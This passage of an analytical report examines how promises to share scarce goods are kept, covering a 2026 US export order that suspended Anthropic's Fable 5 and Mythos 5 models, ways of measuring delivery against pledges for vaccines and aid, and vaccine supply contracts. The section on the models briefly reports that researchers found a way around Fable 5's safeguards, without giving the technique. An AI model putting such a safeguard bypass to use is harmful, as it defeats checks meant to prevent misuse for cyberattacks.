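On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals and hostile states could have used it to break into those systems, so Anthropic did not offer it to the public. Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

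Anthropic itself chose which organisations got access to the model. It named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in credits to cover their use.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company looked for organisations whose software, if successfully attacked, could cause a catastrophe. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Before expanding the programme, Anthropic had worked with the US government, among others.

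This was a reasonable way to choose, because fixing a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who runs it, including people in countries with no member in the programme. But the programme had admitted only about 200 organisations, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic also suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run this kind of work.

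### The launch and the order

Anthropic launched two versions of a successor on 9 June. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but its safeguards passed requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some of those safeguards removed, and only Glasswing members could use it at first. Anthropic planned to expand access to Mythos 5 "in consultation with the US government".

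Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for every customer, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

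The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model. Export controls require a company to get permission before supplying sensitive technology to foreigners, and can apply even to foreigners inside the country.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), the government worried more broadly that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could misuse powerful AI systems.

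In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It argued that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could already do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. It objected to withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people for such a reason, and said that applying the same standard to all developers would stop them from releasing new models. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

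Most of the public detail about the weakness comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down. The government lifted the order 18 days later, after the company had added a safeguard against that technique, and this gives Anthropic's account some support. But officials may also have changed their minds because the shutdown was unpopular or because Anthropic had offered them other concessions.

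An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, raises another criticism, which is that the order sorted people by nationality rather than by the threat they posed. It shut out a French or British specialist defending critical infrastructure but did not address an American cybercriminal. This is a fair criticism of the wording. However, City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* mentions reports that the government originally aimed to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely while officials assessed them, not to target Britain or Europe. If so, the nationality rule was a way to force that withdrawal, and it succeeded.

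### What allied governments tried

Britain spent the following days lobbying the White House to restore its access. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) recounts that a source close to President Donald Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. City AM adds that officials expected any relaxation to apply worldwide. The reported refusal depends on an unnamed source, but it is consistent with what happened, because Britain got Fable 5 back only when everyone else did.

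The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, complained that the most advanced AI in the world had been cut off for everyone in Britain, and argued that the country needed more AI capability of its own. Americans had also lost access to the same models, but they could pressure the government that had issued the order.

Other allies tried to negotiate a general arrangement. At a summit in France that began on 15 June, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. These partners could be countries or companies, according to Rose, Rinke and Payne in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, led talks on the idea with other leaders and AI executives. The European Union also held talks with the White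 House, because Anthropic could not restore access without the administration's agreement.

The EU had a particular grievance because Anthropic had decided in late May to let its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join Project Glasswing. ENISA would have been the first EU body to get Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA among the organisations that lost access on 12 June. But Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU still had to set up secure arrangements, and that an ENISA official had confirmed the agency did not yet have active access. The order therefore probably blocked ENISA's access shortly before it was due to begin.

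ENISA's loss of access is the closest thing to a broken promise in this case. Anthropic had made ENISA a specific offer, and then the US government stopped the company from delivering. COVAX had the same problem when India halted vaccine exports in 2021.

The order listed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not the older Mythos Preview, and some of the programme's early users kept access to that version. These included the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

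### How access returned

Access came back in stages, with American organisations first.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Glasswing members |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US organisations, with government approval |
| 1 July | The public again | Approved US organisations |

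The approval on 26 June covered major companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and limiting it to a small group of vetted partners. The government's caution therefore extended beyond Anthropic, even though that company had been in a dispute with the Pentagon earlier that year.

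On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence for either model. In exchange, the company agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company would give government partners expanded early access to test its most capable models before release. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

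Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5. When the legal ban on foreigners ended, Anthropic had restored the model only to a set of US organisations. It was still working with the government to widen access and consulting officials about which foreigners to admit.

None of the allies obtained an exemption, and Anthropic made the concessions that preceded the reversal. The allies' complaints may have helped, but they had little that the US government urgently needed. In the credibility condition, their cooperation added little to *V*, and they had no treaty or contract with the US government that would have raised *P*.

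Foreign users were lucky that Anthropic wanted to sell to them and that American customers had also lost Fable 5, so the company and its American customers both had a reason to press for its return. That might not be the case next time. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to review whether foreign nationals can reach a restricted model through their systems, and to consider controls based on nationality. If Anthropic and its customers had such controls, the government could cut off foreigners without affecting Americans, and a ban would probably be easier to sustain.

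### Why it was mostly not a broken pledge

Foreign users had bought access or received it from a company. No country had promised them a share by treaty, and the order did not break any American pledge to supply them. Anthropic described its launch as a step towards bringing advanced AI to as many people as possible, "as quickly and as safely as we can". But this goal has no quantity or date, and the mention of safety leaves room for a suspension.

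Most users also lost little. Anthropic's next most capable public model, Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, so people who had switched to Fable 5 at launch went back to the model they had used three days earlier. A three-week interruption to a new product is much less serious than a year's wait for a vaccine.

The reason for withholding was also different. The US government cut off foreigners with the stated aim of preventing misuse, not to save a scarce supply for Americans. This makes the case more like the nuclear suppliers' response to India's 1974 test than like the competition for vaccines.

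The case shows how quickly a technology holder's government can revoke access. The United States took years to stop supplying fuel to India's Tarapur reactors, but in 2026 it needed only a letter, sent late on a Friday afternoon, to end foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models. India could also keep running its reactors for a while on fuel it had already received. An AI company's customer has no such reserve when the service stops and can only switch to another model.

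The interruption may matter more to some users than its short length suggests. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that tools like Mythos will transform the work of people who defend computer systems only if access is reliable and uninterrupted. A power company that builds its defences around a foreign model has to plan for losing it without notice.

### The testing dispute in September

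Two months after the controls ended, Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI for dangerous capabilities, examine its latest model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that the decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced systems. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* cites an insider who said the institute had not received Mythos 5.1, the newest version. The institute had been one of the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos, and had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch.

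By then, ENISA had begun testing Mythos 5 after months of negotiation, but it did not get version 5.1 either. It was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

A government that tests a model gets a different benefit from ordinary use. It learns what attackers might soon be able to do with the model and can prepare, whether or not its companies are customers. Britain's experience shows that this benefit is also easy to withdraw, because testing one version did not entitle the institute to test the next. That one refusal, which was Anthropic's decision, is not enough to show that foreign testing is ending. But the British worry about Washington is understandable, because Anthropic had promised the US government expanded early access as part of its June commitments.

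Access for defensive work widened again in October, when Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access. Security teams could apply to it instead of waiting for the company to select them. By November, vetted security teams and life scientists could apply to use the newest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, and another order like the one in June would override its decision.

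## How to measure the gap between promise and delivery

Nobody had promised Anthropic's foreign users a particular amount of access, so what they lost in June 2026 can't be measured as a percentage of what was promised. Even when a promise includes a number, people can score the same deliveries very differently. The research organisation 3ie, which worked on the first evaluation of COVAX, reported that the scheme came very close to its 2021 target for poorer countries (88%) but fell well short of its overall target (48%).

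By the time it closed in 2023, COVAX had almost reached the overall target too. Yet low-income countries had given a first dose to only 36.1% of their people, according to RTI International. RTI thinks COVAX's objectives were never clear enough. COVAX first aimed for fairness between countries and later also supported fair distribution within them. A count of doses delivered to airports can't show whether distribution within countries was fair.

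### Six stages

There are six stages at which someone might count a shared benefit:

- announced: the holder has said publicly what it will give;
- legally committed: it has signed an agreement to give it;
- funded: someone has set aside or paid the money;
- shipped: the goods have left the holder;
- received: the recipient has them;
- used: someone has been vaccinated, treated or trained.

The totals usually shrink from announcement to signed agreement to delivery. By 1 August 2010, donors had announced about 200 million doses of H1N1 vaccine and signed agreements for 122 million, and WHO had delivered 60.5 million. Deliveries were about 30% of the doses announced and about half of those signed for.

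Official and independent counts of the same donation can also measure different stages of delivery. The State Department reported the COVID-19 vaccine doses that the United States had shipped, while the *U.S. International COVID-19 Vaccine Donations Tracker* from KFF, an American health research organisation, counted only those that countries had received. By late November 2021, Spain had handed 30 million doses to COVAX, which had delivered 8 million of them, according to Think Global Health's *Billions Committed, Millions Delivered*. Spain had done most of what it could, but the people waiting for the other 22 million doses had not yet benefited.

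Usher (2023) reported in *Gavi commits USD 1.65 billion for COVID vaccines* that COVAX still had $2.7 billion unspent in mid-2023 because countries no longer wanted much vaccine. It seems fairest to judge a holder by what it hands over in usable condition, and a whole scheme by what people receive and use.

### The delivery ratio and lateness

The delivery ratio is the amount delivered divided by the amount promised, at a stated date. It treats a dose that arrives on the last day as equal to one that arrived on time. A time-weighted version corrects this by comparing running totals throughout the period. If *Aₜ* is the total due by the end of period *t* and *Dₜ* is the total delivered by then, the time-weighted ratio over *n* periods is

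(*D₁* + *D₂* + … + *Dₙ*) / (*A₁* + *A₂* + … + *Aₙ*).

Suppose a holder promises 100 units in each quarter of a year but delivers most of them at the end.

| Quarter | Promised | Delivered | Total due so far | Total delivered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 200 | 40 |
| 3 | 100 | 110 | 300 | 150 |
| 4 | 100 | 250 | 400 | 400 |
| Sum of running totals | | | 1,000 | 590 |

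The final delivery ratio is 400/400, or 100%. The time-weighted ratio is 590/1,000, or 59%. Dividing the gap of 410 by the 400 units gives an average delay of just over one quarter.

Early deliveries can inflate the time-weighted ratio. A holder that delivered 300 units in the first quarter and then stopped would score 1,200/1,000, or 120%, despite leaving 100 of the 400 promised units undelivered. Capping each running total at the amount due by then lowers the score to 90%. The formula also weights every quarter equally, although in a pandemic the first may matter far more than the last. Anyone who wants the score to reflect that should set the weights before deliveries begin.

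COVAX's record for 2021 looks worse on this measure. It had delivered 38 million doses by 8 April, according to Gavi's *COVAX reaches over 100 economies 42 days after first international delivery* (2021). By mid-September it had delivered 245 million of the 785 million doses planned by then, according to HealthDay's *COVAX cuts global COVID vaccine supply estimates by a quarter* (2021). Linear interpolation between these figures and the year-end totals gives a time-weighted ratio of about 36%, compared with a final ratio of 48%. The H1N1 donations had no delivery schedule, so their time-weighted ratio depends on the assumed due date. If all 200 million doses were due at the start of 2010, it is roughly 18%, compared with a final ratio of 39%.

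### What to divide by

In 2021 COVAX delivered 48% of its original target. *What does COVAX's latest supply forecast tell us?* (Nguyen, 2021) gave a forecast of 1.9 billion doses in June that year, and Gavi cut the forecast to 1.425 billion in September. COVAX delivered 67% of the September forecast and 9% of the 11 billion doses that experts thought the whole world needed. The original target is the right denominator for judging the promise, because countries had made plans around it. If an organisation revises its forecast as it falls behind, comparing its deliveries with that forecast mostly measures how well it forecasts.

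Requests can also be a misleading denominator. Gavi's *COVAX Reporting Framework* (2023) scored COVAX at 100% for allocating the doses that countries had requested. But poorer members requested only 120 million doses for 2023, after first indicating that they would want nearly 550 million, according to Gavi's *COVAX update* (2023). This kind of score improves when a recipient stops asking, perhaps because the goods came too late. The 2023 framework also dropped the separate measures for the humanitarian reserve, the part of COVAX that had done worst, although it still listed the reserve's deliveries.

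The IAEA measures payments to its Technical Cooperation Fund against the fund's target, which is stricter than measuring them against pledges. In 2024, payments were 95% of the target but 99% of pledges. The second figure is higher because it leaves out countries such as Chile and New Zealand, which pledged nothing that year.

### How trackers counted donated doses

Independent groups tracked COVID-19 vaccine donations because governments publicised their pledges much more than their shipments. Think Global Health drew on government websites, official statements, COVAX and the press. On 29 November 2021 it counted 2.74 billion doses pledged, 1.16 billion assigned to particular countries and 567 million delivered, so 21% of the pledged doses had been delivered.

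Duke University's tracker had begun publishing similar ratios that September. Taylor and Biru (2021), in *The World needs more deliveries, not pledges*, reported that China had shipped 75% of its pledge, the highest share among the ten largest donors, and the United States 17%. Ten weeks later Think Global Health put China at 10%. The two trackers used different methods, but China's figure fell mainly because it had raised its pledge from 100 million doses to 850 million. It had delivered 88.5 million, which would have been 89% of the old pledge.

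Promising more therefore lowers a donor's ratio, at least until the new doses arrive. Ratios also make small promises look better. Belgium had delivered 112% of the 7.3 million doses it pledged, while the United States had delivered only about a quarter of its 1.1 billion, but that was 33 times as many doses as Belgium had delivered. Each ratio should be reported with the amounts and the date of the pledge.

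The trackers also had gaps in their data. Taylor and Biru found that sources disagreed on whether the EU had promised 200 million or 250 million doses for 2021. In Launch and Scale Speedometer's *Vaccine Donations*, the Duke team warned that some countries showed 100% only because it had found their shipments but not their pledges, and that others showed 0% because it had no reliable data.

UNICEF had better access, with reports from manufacturers, COVAX's partners and its own staff in more than 140 countries. But even official bodies had to decide what counted as a donation. By September 2022 donors had given COVAX 530 million doses, or 964 million including doses that the United States had "facilitated" through its deal with Pfizer. Donations were a third of COVAX's deliveries on the narrow definition and nearly 60% on the broad one, according to the OECD's *Valuation of donations of excess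 COVID-19 vaccine doses to developing countries* (2022).

### How aid statisticians count

The OECD compiles aid statistics for its Development Assistance Committee, a group of donor governments. Its rules define a commitment as a firm written obligation to provide a specified amount, backed by the necessary funds. A disbursement is the actual payment. The statistics do not include pledges, so if a government announces aid but never signs a commitment, no shortfall is recorded.

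Donors do not all follow the definition of a commitment, according to the OECD's *Commitments' interpretation and reporting practice of selected DAC members* (2022). Denmark counts signed, legally binding agreements. Australia mostly uses the term for its planned spending over several years, and some countries include political pledges. Norway thinks disbursements are a better measure of a donor's effort because they leave less room for interpretation.

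Timing causes another problem, because the statistics record a commitment in full in the year the donor signs it. A donor that commits $100 million and pays it in five equal yearly instalments will seem to have delivered only 20% in the first year. In the second year, the statistics will show a $20 million payment and no new commitment. Checking whether the donor kept its promise therefore requires matching each payment to the original agreement.

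### Quality, and what would have come anyway

Counting doses or dollars doesn't measure how useful the goods were. For 2021, the OECD recommended valuing surplus doses of any vaccine at $6.72 each, and asked donors to claim less if they had paid less. Every donor that reported surplus doses followed this advice except Hungary, which used its own purchase prices. It reported $36 million of aid, 57% more than the $22.9 million the doses were worth at the standard price.

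Shelf life matters more to a health ministry than price. The 2021 guidance required vaccine to have at least ten weeks left on arrival, according to Hellenic Aid's *ODA Valuation of Vaccine Donations*. OECD's *COVID-19 related activities in official development assistance (ODA)* sets a minimum of six months for donations from 2023. A tracker could apply such a rule by not counting doses that arrive too close to expiry. But some donors did not report the details it would need. Five, including Britain and Ireland, reported neither the type nor the total quantity of their surplus vaccine in the relevant fields of the OECD's database, according to Development Initiatives' *Counting excess vaccine donations as ODA inflated aid in 2021*.

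It is harder to establish whether a benefit would have come anyway. Donors counted $2.3 billion of surplus vaccine as aid in 2021. Eurodad's *CSOs call for entire plan to count donated excess COVID-19 vaccines* argues that rich countries never intended these doses for poor ones, and that buying so many kept poor countries from getting vaccine. If a government buys 100 scarce doses that COVAX could have bought and later donates 40 of them, a tracker records a gift of 40, even though poor countries have 60 fewer doses than they might have had.

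The objection is weaker for doses that donors bought specifically for poorer countries, on which they spent $3.5 billion that year, according to Devex's *OECD warns donors against complacency as the worst is yet to come*. These doses are not always easy to separate from surplus ones, since some governments told the OECD that they had deliberately ordered extra doses to give away. From 2023, surplus doses count as aid only if a developing country or an international health body has asked for them. This is a sensible test of whether the recipient wanted the doses, but it does not show what would have happened without the donation.

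### The cases compared

The table applies the delivery ratio to the main promises in the earlier cases, without weighting for time.

| Promise | Amount promised | Amount delivered | Date | Delivery ratio | Quality of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank of nuclear material | 5,070 kg of uranium-235 | A few grams | By 1997 | Near 0% | Fair; few countries asked for any |
| NPT, Article IV | "Fullest possible exchange" | Unmeasurable | – | None: no quantity | – |
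| American fuel for Tarapur | What the station needed until 1993, up to a limit | Deliveries until the early 1980s | 1993 | None: a limit, not an amount | Good on dates |
| IAEA Technical Cooperation Fund | €96.0m (target) | €91.2m | End of 2024 | 95% | Good; payments listed by country |
| Contracts under the Nagoya Protocol | Mostly confidential | Mostly confidential | 2025 | None: no totals | Poor |
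| Cali Fund | No fixed amount | $7,085 | October 2026 | None: rates only suggested | Good |
| H1N1 vaccine donations | About 200m doses | 78m doses | October 2010 | 39% | Good; arrivals listed by country |
| Influenza partnership contribution | About $392m | $350m | 2026 | About 89% | Rough; both figures approximate |
| Influenza vaccine contracts | About 11% of pandemic output | Nothing yet due | 2026 | None: no influenza pandemic | Poor; many terms confidential |
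| COVAX, poorer countries | 950m doses | 833m doses | End of 2021 | 88% | Good |
| COVAX, all countries | 2bn doses | 957m doses | End of 2021 | 48% | Good |
| COVAX, all countries | 2bn doses | 1.98bn doses | End of 2023 | 99% | Good |
| Governments' COVID-19 dose donations | 2.74bn doses | 567m doses | 29 November 2021 | 21% | Fair; official and press reports |
| Credits for Project Glasswing | Up to $100m | Unknown | 2026 | None: a limit, not an amount | Poor |
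| Foreign access to Anthropic's models | No quantity | Interrupted in June | 2026 | None: no quantity | Good on dates |

Averaging the ratios would be a mistake because some of the denominators are pledges, others are targets that no single holder had promised to meet, and a euro paid into a fund is not comparable to a dose of vaccine. The promises that have a ratio may also be better kept than the rest. A holder that expects to give up a lot by sharing has good reason to avoid naming a quantity, since nobody can then show exactly how far it fell short.

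### What a checkable promise of AI access would specify

Suppose an AI company promised to help hospitals in poorer countries. It could make the promise checkable by specifying that 100 named hospitals can each send 50,000 free requests a month, for three years, to the strongest model it sells to anyone. That is 5 million requests a month. If the company provided capacity for only 4 million, the delivery ratio would be 80%, even if the hospitals sent just 1 million. Counting accounts would be much less informative, because a hospital with an account might be limited to a few requests a day.

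The wording about the strongest model matters because companies often replace their models. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 when a newer version already existed. A promise that named Mythos 5 could have a perfect delivery ratio while its recipients fell further behind. A promise should also state how soon recipients get each new model and which requests the company may pass to a weaker one, as Fable 5's safeguards did with questions about cybersecurity.

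The measure should also include a rule for interruptions. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 of the first 22 days after its launch, so customers had it for about 14% of that time. Over a full year, the same interruption would reduce availability only to about 95%. A hospital that relies on a model every day would therefore want a limit on the length of any single outage as well as an annual average. The company could reasonably want an exception for government orders and serious safety problems, but the lost days should still count in the delivery ratio, because it measures what hospitals received, whatever the reason for the outage.

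Someone outside the company must also be able to check whether it kept its promise. Hospitals can count their own requests and time the replies, but they may be unable to tell which model answered. An auditor could compare the company's records with the hospitals' and test whether the hospitals' model performs as well as the one paying customers use. The auditor should also record what the hospitals could already get from other public models, because the promise benefits them only to the extent that it improves on those.

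## Did binding contracts hold better than political pledges?

An auditor can establish that a company broke its promise, but can't make it deliver. Courts sometimes can, which helps explain why developing countries want "legally binding contracts" in the pandemic talks. The record only partly supports this demand, because contracts helped buyers recover money but did much less to get scarce goods delivered during an emergency.

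### Who can enforce a promise

A pledge, such as the promises in 2009 to donate H1N1 vaccine, is unenforceable. A treaty duty binds governments under international law, and a supply contract is an enforceable agreement to deliver stated goods on stated terms. Some holders of scarce goods hand over a stock before anyone needs it, which leaves little to enforce.

| Kind of promise | Who can enforce it | Where | How fast |
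|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Nobody | Nowhere | Never |
| Treaty duty | Other governments | Before an arbitrator or international court, often only if both sides agree | Usually years, if at all |
| Supply contract | The buyer | Before the court or arbitrator that the contract names | Two months from lawsuit to interim order (AstraZeneca); a year from claim to settlement (Novavax) |
| Stock already handed over | Nobody needs to | Wherever the stock is | Five days from decision to first arrivals (Tamiflu, 2009) |

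### The EU's contract with AstraZeneca

In August 2020 the European Commission, acting for the EU's member states, ordered 300 million doses of the COVID-19 vaccine that AstraZeneca was developing with Oxford University. Under the European Commission's *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2020), the company would supply them at cost and the Commission would pay €336 million in advance, two-thirds of it within five working days. Although this was a purchase rather than a promise to share, it is a useful test because the EU had far more money and legal power than COVAX, so a contract that could not protect the EU would probably not protect a poor country either.

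AstraZeneca promised the EU its "Best Reasonable Efforts", which the contract defines as what a company of similar size and resources would do, given the urgent need for a vaccine. It could therefore fail to deliver and still keep its promise, provided it had tried hard enough. The definition gave little guidance on which failures were excusable. A Belgian plant seems to have fallen behind because its cell cultures yielded too little. JD Supra's *Best Reasonable Efforts to end a global pandemic* points out that the EU's contract with CureVac listed yield as a factor in judging the company's efforts, while AstraZeneca's did not.

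In January 2021 AstraZeneca announced that it would miss its targets. It delivered 30 million of the 120 million doses promised for the first quarter, according to Medical Xpress' *Court order on AstraZeneca falls short of EU demand* (2021). For the second quarter the Commission expected 70 million of the promised 180 million, according to DW's *EU seeks fines for AstraZeneca over COVID vaccine delays*. On those figures, AstraZeneca would have delivered 33% of the doses promised for the first half of the year.

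### Britain's competing contract

AstraZeneca was supplying Britain at the same time. Its chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said in an interview that the company had "no obligations, just best efforts" towards the EU, according to EU Reporter. The company also argued that the EU had signed later than Britain, so the factories supplying it were still catching up.

The signing dates do not support this. A British government notice on Contracts Finder (2020) dates the British contract to 28 August 2020, a day after the EU's. The British contract also required only best reasonable efforts, according to The London Economic. But Britain had started organising its purchases earlier, launching its vaccine taskforce two months before the EU set up the board that oversaw EU buying, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022). A factory with two more months to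 solve its problems could well have been ahead by January.

LSE's *Has the UK really outperformed the EU on Covid-19 vaccinations?* (2021) gives a simpler explanation. AstraZeneca had promised preferential supply to Britain and fair supply to the EU, could not do both, and chose to breach the contract that would cost it less. This is an inference, because AstraZeneca would not tell CNN how it ranked its customers, according to KION. A higher price is unlikely to have been the reason. *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Mene Pangalos* (2024), a former AstraZeneca executive's evidence to Britain's COVID-19 inquiry, says the vaccine was supplied at no profit during the pandemic. If LSE's explanation is right, the gain from withholding (*G* in the credibility condition) was mostly the avoided cost of breaching the other contract.

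Under AstraZeneca's contract with the EU, its contract with Britain was a weak excuse for delays. The company had guaranteed to the EU that it had no conflicting obligations. The EU contract excused delays caused by competing agreements that the Commission itself had made, but it had no similar exception for agreements with other governments. It also counted British plants as EU manufacturing sites, in a clause quoted in BioPharma Reporter's *EU Commission publishes COVID-19 vaccine AstraZeneca contract amid row* (2021).

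### What the Brussels court changed

The Commission started a formal dispute procedure against AstraZeneca in March and sued in April, asking for 90 million more doses by the end of June. On 18 June a Brussels court issued an interim order requiring the company to deliver 50 million by 27 September. Cyprus Mail's *AZ says EU loses legal bid for more supplies by end June* (2021) gives the schedule as 15 million doses by 26 July, 20 million by 23 August and the remaining 15 million by 27 September. AstraZeneca would owe €10 for each dose it failed to deliver by a deadline.

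Both sides claimed victory, and their accounts of the ruling are selective but compatible. According to the European Commission's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021), the court found that the company had deliberately kept a British plant for Britain, although that plant yielded twice as much as the others, and had apparently breached its guarantee about conflicting obligations. AstraZeneca emphasised that the court had dismissed the Commission's other demands and had not given the EU priority over other customers, Euronews (2021) reported. It also said the court had accepted that the company's difficulties contributed substantially to the delay, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *AstraZeneca Welcomes Court Ruling on Supply of COVID-19 Vaccine to Europe*.

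The order did little to speed up deliveries. Doses delivered since the end of March counted towards the 50 million, and more than 40 million had already arrived. AstraZeneca therefore had over three months to deliver fewer than 10 million doses, and it expected to do so by the end of June, before the first deadline. The company was never likely to pay the maximum penalty of €500 million.

The ruling may have mattered more as a bargaining tool. It undermined AstraZeneca's argument that the EU had no claim on the British plants, and the court was due to hear the case again in late September. On 3 September the two sides settled, with AstraZeneca agreeing to deliver 135 million doses by the end of the year and the remaining 65 million later, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Deal ends legal row between EU and AstraZeneca* (2021). On that schedule, the EU would have 235 million of its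 300 million doses (78%) six months after it had expected all of them. Because of the settlement, no court gave a final ruling on whether AstraZeneca had broken the contract.

By the end of 2021 the EU had received nearly 952 million doses, most of them from Pfizer. Its contracts with eight manufacturers had done more to protect its supply than its lawsuit against one of them.

The European Court of Auditors found that most of the EU's vaccine contracts lacked specific terms for dealing with supply disruptions. This left the Commission with few options except going to court, the auditors told The Brussels Times (*The European Commission improved the procurement of vaccines during the pandemic*). They also found that none of the Commission's eight advance purchase agreements gave the EU priority access, whereas the British and American agreements did. Later contracts had firmer delivery terms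 and penalties.

### Gavi's money back from Novavax

Gavi's dispute with the American vaccine maker Novavax came after the shortage had ended. Gavi agreed in May 2021 to buy 350 million doses for COVAX and paid $700 million in advance. MedCity News reported that, according to Novavax, Gavi had ordered only about 2 million by mid-November 2022. Novavax ended the agreement and argued that it could keep the advance because Gavi had failed to buy the doses. Gavi accused Novavax of breaching the agreement, demanded a refund and filed for arbitration in early 2023.

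Gavi and Novavax settled in February 2024, before the arbitration hearing. Novavax had paid $75 million and would pay up to $80 million a year until the end of 2028, according to Gavi (2024). It could supply vaccine to poorer countries instead of paying some or all of the yearly amount in cash. It also offered a vaccine credit of up to $225 million if there was enough demand. The total could therefore reach $700 million, as BioPharma Dive notes, the same as Gavi's advance.

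Without the extra credit, Gavi's settlement comes to $475 million, most of it spread over five years. At an interest rate of 5%, those payments were worth roughly $425 million when the two sides settled, or about 60% of the advance. That is still far more than Gavi could have expected to recover from a broken pledge. But WHO had ended the emergency nine months earlier and COVAX had closed, so the money came too late to buy vaccine for people who had needed it in 2021.

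### How a government can stop a company from delivering

The AstraZeneca and Novavax disputes were between a buyer and a seller, but a government can also prevent a willing seller from delivering. It can require companies to get a permit, called an export authorisation, before they ship goods abroad, and then refuse or delay it. It can also issue a priority order, which makes a factory fill the government's order before anyone else's. Foreign customers may then have to wait for the production line and the ingredients, even without an export ban.

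If a government blocks exports, a force majeure clause may make the foreign buyer's contract useless. The clause in the EU's contract with AstraZeneca covers embargoes, shortages, epidemics and the acts of any government authority, if the event is beyond the company's reasonable control. Suppose a company must deliver 4 million doses a month to a foreign buyer and pay €10 for each missing dose. It owes €40 million a month if it sells the doses to someone else, but probably nothing if its government refuses the export permit, and the buyer has no contract with that government.

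AstraZeneca had accepted its obligations to Britain voluntarily, so it could hardly call them an event beyond its control. If the British government had ordered the plant to supply Britain first, the company would have had a much better defence. Governments that want to be supplied first therefore have a reason to use orders instead of contracts.

Export controls also overrode Gavi's deal with the Serum Institute and the Tarapur fuel agreement and, for a few weeks, interrupted Anthropic's service to its paying customers. None of these customers had a contract that could bind the legislature or government that controlled exports.

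A treaty could at least make such a ban illegal under international law, because governments are parties to it. The Pandemic Agreement does not clearly do this, and even if it did, a legislature could still pass a conflicting law and accept the diplomatic consequences.

### Contracts and pledges compared

In the worst months of a shortage, contracts did not clearly outperform pledges. AstraZeneca was on course to deliver a third of the doses it had contracted to supply to the EU by mid-2021. Governments had delivered 21% of their pledged COVID-19 doses by November 2021, and 39% of their H1N1 pledges by October 2010. The promises had different deadlines, so the differences between these percentages mean little. Companies may also sign contracts mainly for amounts they already expect to deliver, which would make contracts look more effective than they are.

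Contracts did affect who went short of vaccines. Buyers who committed money early tended to do better, particularly the United States and Britain, which had also negotiated priority. But Gavi had also paid the Serum Institute early, and most COVAX members still lost their doses when India halted exports. Early payment worked best for governments with factories on their own territory.

Courts and arbitrators can enforce a duty to pay money more easily than a duty to supply goods. If a court orders payment two years late, with interest, the recipient can still spend the money. A vaccine dose that arrives two years late may be worthless, and a court cannot produce doses that a factory failed to make. Money also lets a buyer go to another supplier, but only if one has goods to sell.

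However, a legal duty to pay is hard to enforce if the creditor has no strong means of collecting, as late payments to the IAEA's compulsory budget show. Novavax had more reason to settle, because an arbitrator could have ordered it to pay far more at once. No one has comparable power over a large government.

### Would firmer terms mean smaller promises?

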